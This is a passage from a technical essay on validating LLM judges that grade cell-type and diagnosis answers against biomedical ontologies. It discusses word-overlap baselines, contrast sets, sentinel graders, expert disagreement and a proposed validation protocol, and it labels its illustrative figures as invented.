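| "Natural killer cell" | yes | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| "Lymphocyte" | yes | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "B cell" | yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| "Innate killer lymphocyte with CD16 and little CD56" | no | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| "NK cell, or possibly a CD8 T cell" | no | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| "B-lineage natural killer cell" | no | 6 | 0 | 5 |

On the five answers that map to the ontology, both judges have a rho of 1.00 with closeness. On all eight answers, rho is 0.99 for judge C and 0.20 for judge D, which doesn't recognize a correct description and gives full marks to a cell type that doesn't exist. A study that dropped the three unmapped answers would report the same perfect correlation for both judges.

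Giving unmapped answers a large default distance doesn't solve the problem. If all three get a distance of 10, judge C's rho falls to 0.37, because the judge recognised a correct answer that the program couldn't map.

When only 6% of answers are unmapped, as in the Mondo benchmark, dropping them would usually change the overall correlation much less. The judge would still be untested on those answers, and the unmapped share may be higher for models that hedge or write long answers.

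Selection of this kind also affects tests of grounding. Zhang and Ji tested GCTHarmony only on cell names whose correct term was on a list of 424 common terms, out of 3,076 in the ontology. In the median test set, the list covered 80% of the correct terms. The error rates of 1% and 2% therefore exclude the rarer cell types. Agreement was slightly lower when the program could choose from the whole ontology. The names also came from published datasets, where biologists had already given each group of cells a short label. A language model's free-text answers may be harder to match.

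### From short labels to explanations

A cell type or a disease usually corresponds to one concept, but a caption or an explanation contains many, and a larger share of them may have no identifier. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* reports that, for the median patient, 23.1% of the features RareSeek-R1 used to reach a correct diagnosis had no term in the Human Phenotype Ontology. The average was above 40% for three diseases, including two childhood cancers.

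One such feature is treatment with sildenafil, a common drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The drug is a useful clue to the patient's disease, but it isn't an abnormal trait, so the ontology has no term for it. Adding other ontologies that cover drugs, scans and procedures would recover some of these features.

Identifiers also don't capture what an explanation states about its concepts. "CD16 is present and CD56 is low" and "CD16 is absent and CD56 is high" mention the same two proteins but describe different cells. A program can check for negation, as Synthetic Hospital's does, but checking whether a symptom supports the diagnosis the model drew from it is harder.

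A correct label can also come from bad reasoning. Chouayfati and colleagues point out that a model may guess the right disease without asking about the symptoms needed to establish it. Its diagnostic distance would still be zero. They therefore propose a reliability score that gives credit only if the diagnosis is correct and the questions were sufficiently relevant to it.

Park and colleagues' results show how a measure can work for labels but fail for longer text. They also asked models and physicians to summarise each patient's record, and scored the summaries against a list of up to 20 key findings. The ten models scored from 0.39 to 0.55. The physicians averaged 0.05, although they had done about as well as the best models at listing diagnoses.

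The physicians' summaries probably scored so much lower because they were brief and left out findings another doctor wouldn't need, while more complete summaries score higher. They are unlikely to have been that much worse.

An LLM judge could in principle decide which omissions matter, but a good correlation with ontology distance on cell type names is no evidence that it can. For captions and scientific questions, Zhao and colleagues had to check their judge against expert preferences instead.

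### Choosing a program, a judge or both

The main advantages of direct grading are reproducibility and transparency. Lim and colleagues built a table that assigns a code to each of the 4,905 different diagnoses their models produced, so the same wording gets the same code whichever model wrote it. Anyone with the table can see why an answer lost points, correct a wrong code, or recalculate all the scores under another rule.

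Lim and colleagues also object that an LLM judge's criteria are implicit and can change with the model or the prompt. This is a fair criticism of the judge they used for top-5 accuracy, which received only two diagnoses and a one-line question asking whether the prediction was correct. A detailed rubric would make the criteria more explicit, but the judge could still apply them inconsistently.

An LLM judge is useful because it can grade a description that matches no term, a hedged answer or a paragraph of reasoning. Unlike a program that has only the hierarchy, it can also take the question into account, as the physician in the study by Kokash and colleagues did when he accepted "adverse drug reaction" for "adverse event".

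Grading directly with the ontology is usually better for short labels in a field it covers well, if the researchers can state in advance how much credit a parent, child or sibling term deserves. If they can't, an LLM judge will have to decide. For captions and explanations, researchers can use the ontology to check individual facts, but an LLM judge or a person has to assess the rest.

Some evaluations combine the two methods. SC-Arena gives the ontology to the judge as evidence. Zhan and colleagues use ontologies to set a score that the judge can raise but not lower. H-DDx uses a language model for grounding and a fixed formula for the grade.

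Another option is to have a program grade the answers that map to the ontology with high confidence and send the rest to a judge. This would keep most grades reproducible. The judge would then need its own check on the answers it receives, because its agreement with ontology distance on the answers the program grades would be irrelevant.

The program and the judge would also have to be equally strict. If the judge were more lenient, a model could raise its score by giving vague answers that don't map to the ontology.

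## What would a more convincing validation look like?

A single correlation with ontology distance can't show whether a judge recognises correct answers, compares wording, benefits from easy questions or repeats a hierarchy it has learned. A better study would add measurements whose results should differ depending on which explanation is true. Researchers can make several of these measurements using only the answers they already have.

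### Simple baselines

Many Cell Ontology names contain the name of a broader type. "Mature natural killer cell", for example, contains the name of its parent, "natural killer cell". A program that counts shared words will therefore produce scores that correlate with ontology distance to some extent, even though it uses no biological knowledge. Researchers should score the judge's set of answers with such a program and with one that compares embeddings, and report how well each program's scores correlate with ontology distance.

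A partial correlation estimates how much of the judge's agreement with the ontology remains once word overlap is held constant:

$$r_{sd\cdot w} = \frac{r_{sd} - r_{sw}\,r_{dw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sw}^2)(1-r_{dw}^2)}}$$

As before, $s$ is the judge's score and $d$ is closeness in the ontology, while $w$ is the word overlap between the answer and the correct label. The formula also works with rank correlations. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with closeness at 0.62 and with overlap at 0.5, and overlap correlates with closeness at 0.6. Then

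$$r_{sd\cdot w} = \frac{0.62 - 0.5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.64}} = \frac{0.32}{0.69} = 0.46$$

If wording were the only connection between scores and closeness, their correlation would be $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ and the partial correlation would be zero. In this invented example the correlation is 0.62, so the judge responds to something besides wording. But the word counter alone reaches 0.60, so the correlation with closeness gives no reason to prefer the judge.

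The partial correlation of 0.46 could be too high or too low. If the overlap measure is crude and treats "NK" and "natural killer" as unrelated, some of the effect of wording remains in the 0.46. But correct answers share words with the label because they are correct, and the formula removes that legitimate agreement too. It is therefore best to report both 0.62 and 0.46.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) checked an LLM judge in this way in *BenGER*, a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law. They used 45 exam solutions: 15 written by people without AI help, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by language models. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing where it came from. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average human grade, compared with 0.70 for BLEU and 0.72 for METEOR, which both measure word overlap. Controlling for the length of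 the solution weakened the link between word overlap and human grades but didn't remove it.

METEOR can track the reviewers' grades without assessing legal reasoning, because good solutions cite the same statutes and follow the same four-step scheme as the reference solution, and the reviewers graded with that reference in hand. Still, 0.76 looks less impressive next to 0.72 than alone.

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge favours wording that resembles the reference. For each solution, they subtracted the average human grade from the judge's score and correlated the difference with word overlap. A bias towards similar wording would make this correlation positive. It was -0.54 for BLEU, -0.44 for ROUGE and -0.43 for METEOR, and they conclude that the judge gives high-overlap solutions less credit than people do.

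A negative correlation between overlap and the judge's score minus the human grade can also arise if the judge's scores are bunched more tightly than the human grades. The judge then undergrades the best solutions, which also tend to have the most overlap. Suppose the judge's scores had half the spread of the human grades, and both correlated with overlap at 0.70. Given the judge-human correlation of 0.76, the difference would correlate with overlap at -0.50, although neither grader favoured or penalised similar wording more than the other. Rescaling both sets of grades to the same spread before subtracting would remove this effect. Because there are only 45 solutions, Nagl and colleagues treat the figures as indicating the direction of the effect but not its precise size.

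Word overlap does much worse on other tasks. In *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026), experienced teachers read three comments on the same piece of student work and picked the one whose ideas differed most. The researchers measured how far each automatic method was from the teachers' choices, with 0 as perfect agreement. For comments on mathematical reasoning, uniform guessing and BLEU both scored 0.650, while an LLM judge scored 0.541. *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) also found that BLEU and BERTScore agreed with human scores on statistics problems much less than LLM judges did. A baseline's strength depends on the task, so each validation has to measure it on its own task.

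The reference, like the judge, needs to be checked for reliance on surface form. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took five public datasets for validating judges and tested how well predictors could reproduce the labels using only the surface form of a text. These predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot comparisons. A judge could therefore agree with many of those labels without assessing content.

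### Contrast sets

A contrast set consists of small groups of answers for which the rival explanations predict different scores. Researchers in machine translation have used the idea for years. *ACES* (2022), for example, includes translations that fit an ambiguous reference translation equally well, so a metric can identify the correct one only by using the source sentence.

The natural killer question, where the correct answer is the CD16-positive subtype, provides two useful pairs. The word counts again split hyphenated words.

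| Pair of answers | Links from the correct type | Words shared with the label | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CD16+CD56+ NK cell" (a synonym) / "CD16-negative, CD56-bright natural killer cell" | 0 / 2 | 3 / 5 | the synonym |
| "Natural killer cell" / "CD16-negative, CD56-bright natural killer cell" | 2 / 2 | 3 / 5 | "natural killer cell", if a false detail is worse than a missing one |

A judge that compares wording gets both pairs wrong. A judge that counts links gets the first pair right but has no basis for choosing in the second. Only a judge that considers the answers' claims about the cell should do well on many pairs like the second.

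Experts have to decide which answer in each pair is better, because the researchers' own expectations are often wrong. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims, such as changing "may improve performance in this basin" to cover all basins. They meant 288 edits to stretch a claim beyond its evidence. Three annotators judged them without knowing which version was the original, and in 42 cases the majority did not see the intended change.

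Chen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on the remaining edits and on others that didn't change the meaning. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, such as changes to format or word order, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have mattered. Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21.0% of the time.

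The two percentages have to be read together, because a judge that always returned 3 out of 5 would be perfectly stable, and a judge that returned random scores would react to many real changes. Chen and colleagues therefore compared judges at similar levels of stability, using the same rule to turn every judge's scores into verdicts.

Nam and colleagues tested stability by taking two comments that embedding models had rated as very different and rewriting them in a more formal style without changing the content. The similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while those from two LLM judges changed by 5% or less. The test used only one pair of comments, but it would be easy to run on hundreds of cell type answers by swapping abbreviations for full names.

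Researchers can also keep the answer and change what the judge compares it with. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) takes a good translation, replaces its source sentence or its reference with an incompatible one, and measures how far the score drops. To test a cell type judge this way, researchers could keep the answer "natural killer cell" and replace the correct label with "hepatocyte", a liver cell. If the score stays high, the judge is rewarding plausible names whether or not they are correct.

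A contrast set has to be large enough to show whether a judge does better than chance. If a judge picks the better answer in 60 of 100 independent pairs, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 69%, which is barely distinguishable from chance. With 70 of 100, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%. A tie, such as a score of 3 for both answers, should count as half a success because the judge has not picked either one.

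### Graders that can't judge the answer

Another way to test a validation is to include a grader that can't possibly do the job. If that grader gets a good result, the validation is too weak.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, call such graders sentinel metrics. They examined how WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, ranks automatic metrics by their agreement with human ratings. They trained three sentinels on past ratings. One received only the source sentence, one only the reference translation, and one only the translation it had to grade. Without that translation, the first two could not measure its quality.

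The table shows their ranks for Chinese-to-English translation in 2023, and that of GEMBA-MQM, a metric that prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors. Metrics that didn't differ significantly share a rank.

| Metric | All translations pooled | Compared within each source sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only sentinel | 4th | 14th (last) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 5th | 14th (last) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 3rd | 11th |
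| GEMBA-MQM | 7th | 1st |

The source-only sentinel did well in the pooled test because it had learned to predict low ratings for sentences that are hard to translate. This is enough to correlate with human ratings across sentences, but it doesn't help compare two translations of the same sentence. An LLM-based metric ranked below all three sentinels in the pooled test, but it was in the top group when translations were compared within each sentence.

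WMT added the sentinels to its 2024 evaluation. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, then used them to choose between statistics, reasoning that a sound statistic should rank sentinels low. For English-to-German translation, the source-only sentinel had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.26 with human ratings, which ranked it 13th of 26 metrics, above BERTScore (0.20) and BLEU (0.15). Dilanni and Deutsch propose pooling and correlating only the differences between translations of the same sentence. With this statistic, the source-only and reference-only sentinels both score exactly zero.

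An ontology study can build similar graders without training a model:

- A question-only grader gives every answer to a question the same score, which is the average closeness that a separate group of systems reached on that question.
- A system-only grader gives every answer from a system that system's average closeness on other questions.
- A label-blind grader is the LLM judge itself, without the correct label or the ontology chain.

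In the earlier example with one easy and one hard question, the judge ranked the answers to each question in reverse order and still had a pooled rho of 0.54. A grader that saw only the questions would get 0.88 on the same six answers. Reporting that figure would make it clear that the pooled correlation was measuring question difficulty.

Shuffling the inputs gives another baseline. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) tested whether a metric's scores stay similar when an automatic transcript or back-translation replaces the true source text. With one such substitute, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.94. With the source sentences in random order, the correlation was still 0.58, so the metric could reach more than half of that correlation without the correct source. An equivalent test for a judge would shuffle the correct labels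 among the questions and report the resulting correlation next to the real one.

### More than one reference

Narayanan's comparison of expert and crowdworker ratings shows how much a judge's correlation depends on the reference. The data come from SummEval, in which 16 systems each summarised 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. The table gives Pearson correlations between the judge's scores and each group's average rating.

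| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, as the last column shows, but even the better judges hardly agreed with them. Across six models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

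Narayanan then found that the system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is no more than chance. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the source article instead. They were responding to something largely shared by all 16 summaries of an article, so their ratings could not help rank the systems.

A correlation depends on both the judge and the reference, so reporting that a judge has a correlation of 0.55 is incomplete without naming the reference. It also depends on the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three blinded raters checked one LLM judge on three tasks, and the rank correlation was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms.

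Narayanan's result comes from only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. The experts also had a second round in which they saw each other's first scores, and the crowdworkers didn't, so the gap may be due to the procedure as much as to who the raters were. The study doesn't show which group was right. Few datasets can be used to repeat the comparison, because most merge their raters' scores into one. Of the 13 resources Narayanan checked, only SummEval supported the comparison for single items.

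The same variance check works for ontology distances. If they vary greatly between cell types but hardly at all between systems, they are a poor reference for ranking systems.

Averaging within a group can also hide a disagreement that matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Three answers reached the right conclusion but left out the statute that decided the case, and the official rules don't specify how to grade that omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 judges, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading.

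The over-general answer "natural killer cell" poses a similar problem. If two biologists give it a 4 and a third gives it a 1, the average is 3, a grade none of them gave. A study that picks the judge closest to that average will tend to pick one that shares the majority's view. Researchers should publish each expert's grades and decide how to grade answers that leave out details before they test the judge.

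### Same quality, different methods

Baselines, contrast sets and extra references all address the judge's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a general way to examine this. The researcher measures at least two qualities with at least two methods and correlates all the results with one another.

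Different methods should agree when they measure the same quality, which Campbell and Fiske call convergent validity. Measurements of different qualities should agree less, even when they come from the same method (discriminant validity).

For cell types, the two qualities could be whether the answer names the right lineage and whether its details are right. The judge and a group of experts would score them separately. These numbers are invented:

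| | Judge, lineage | Judge, details | Experts, lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge, details** | 0.85 | | |
| **Experts, lineage** | 0.60 | 0.55 | |
| **Experts, details** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

In the full matrix, the judge's scores for lineage and details correlate at 0.85, while the experts' ratings correlate at only 0.30, so the judge is mostly giving one overall impression twice. Its detail scores even correlate more strongly with the experts' lineage ratings (0.55) than with their detail ratings (0.45). Researchers who measured only lineage would see just the 0.60 correlation between judge and experts, and would probably call the judge valid.

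*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applies the matrix to two personality questionnaires that language models filled in. It counts a scale as measuring its own trait only if the scale's correlation with the matching scale exceeds its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. In the invented matrix, the corresponding difference is 0.10 for lineage and -0.10 for details.

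A third method uses the ontology. A program can check whether an answer falls under the right broad type and separately count the levels of detail it omits or gets wrong. This is more informative than a single distance, which mixes the two.

### A statistic for each use

The right statistic depends on what the judge will be used for. BenGER is unusual in reporting a statistic for each of several uses, and the results vary a lot.

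| Use of the judge | Statistic | Result for GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | rank correlation between systems' average scores | 0.92 to 0.97 with five other LLM judges |
| Grading one answer | Pearson's $r$ and average error against the mean human grade | 0.76, and 10.8 points out of 100 |
| Applying a pass mark | Cohen's kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 |
| Replacing one human reviewer | share of reviewers that the judge matches or beats | 3 of 5 on human-written solutions, 0 of 5 on model-written ones |

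The ranking figure compares LLM judges with each other, so it shows that the ranking hardly depends on which judge is used. It doesn't show that people would agree with the ranking. As in the earlier examples of averaging, agreement on rankings hid disagreement on single answers. On BenGER's larger set of 581 published exam cases, BERTScore ranked the 12 systems almost exactly as the judge did (rho 0.97), but its scores for single solutions had a correlation of only 0.37 with the judge's. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found the same pattern in machine translation, with much lower correlations for single segments than for whole systems.

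The judge's average error of 10.8 points compares well with the disagreement among human reviewers. The three human grades for a solution spanned 23.9 points on average. If human grades are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from the mean of the other three.

The replacement test in the last row of the table gives a more worrying result. It checks whether the judge or a given reviewer agrees more closely with the remaining reviewers, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. GPT-5.4-mini passed on human-written solutions but failed completely on model-written ones, which are most of what a benchmark has to grade. Even the pass is uncertain, because with only five reviewers its 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

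A validation of a pass mark should report kappa along with how many bad answers passed and how many good answers failed. A lenient judge and a harsh one can have the same kappa but cause very different problems.

### A protocol for a cell type judge

Suppose a laboratory wants a judge to grade new models' answers, each of which names a single cell type, with a pass mark of 3 out of 5. The sample sizes below are suggestions.

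1. **Fix the rules first.** The researchers write down the intended use, the credit for missing and false details, the ontology release and the distance formula. They also state which results would count as failure.

2. **Draw the sample.** They choose 60 gene-expression profiles with 60 different cell types and collect answers from five systems, some strong and some weak. All 300 answers stay in, including those that match no ontology term. If the researchers later oversample rare answers, they should select them by distance or at random, and not by the judge's score. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) selected responses by judges' scores and warns that its agreement figures come from a deliberately varied sample.

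3. **Collect expert grades.** Three biologists grade every answer alone, once for lineage, once for details and once overall. They see the correct label but not the system's name, the distance or the judge's score. At a minute per answer, this takes each of them five hours.

4. **Run the graders.** The judge scores all 300 answers twice, with and without the ontology chain. The researchers also score the answers by word overlap, embedding similarity and ontology distance, and with the question-only, system-only and label-blind graders.

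5. **Test contrast pairs.** The biologists label 100 pairs of answers at equal distance and 100 pairs in which wording and distance disagree. The researchers add 100 rewordings that shouldn't change the grade.

6. **Report the results by use.** The main figure is the correlation between the judge and the experts within each profile, averaged over the 60 profiles. Its 95% interval would be about 0.13 either way at worst. The report also gives the average error, the kappa and the two error counts at the pass mark, each expert's agreement with the others, and separate results for unmapped answers. Intervals should treat the profile as the unit, and profiles on which all five scores tie need their own count.

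The correlation with ontology distance still belongs in the report, but as one comparison among several. The following results would count against the judge:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Word overlap agrees with the experts as well as the judge does | The judge adds nothing to a free program |
| Ontology distance agrees with the experts as well as the judge does | The judge is unnecessary for answers that match a term |
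| The pooled correlation is high, but the correlation within profiles is near zero | The judge recognises easy profiles or strong systems |
| The judge picks the better answer in about half of the equal-distance pairs | The judge can't grade near misses |
| Rewording moves the score as often as a change of meaning does | The judge responds to style |
| Kappa between the judge and the experts is well below kappa between experts | The judge shouldn't apply the pass mark |
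| Agreement with the experts falls sharply on unmapped answers | The judge fails where a program can't replace it |

The same protocol can be used to validate a diagnosis judge, with physicians in place of biologists and an added rating of the harm a wrong answer could cause. Harmful errors should have a separate limit, because a few of them barely affect a correlation. If the judge accepts "type 2 diabetes" as correct for a patient with type 1, that counts against it even if its average agreement is high.
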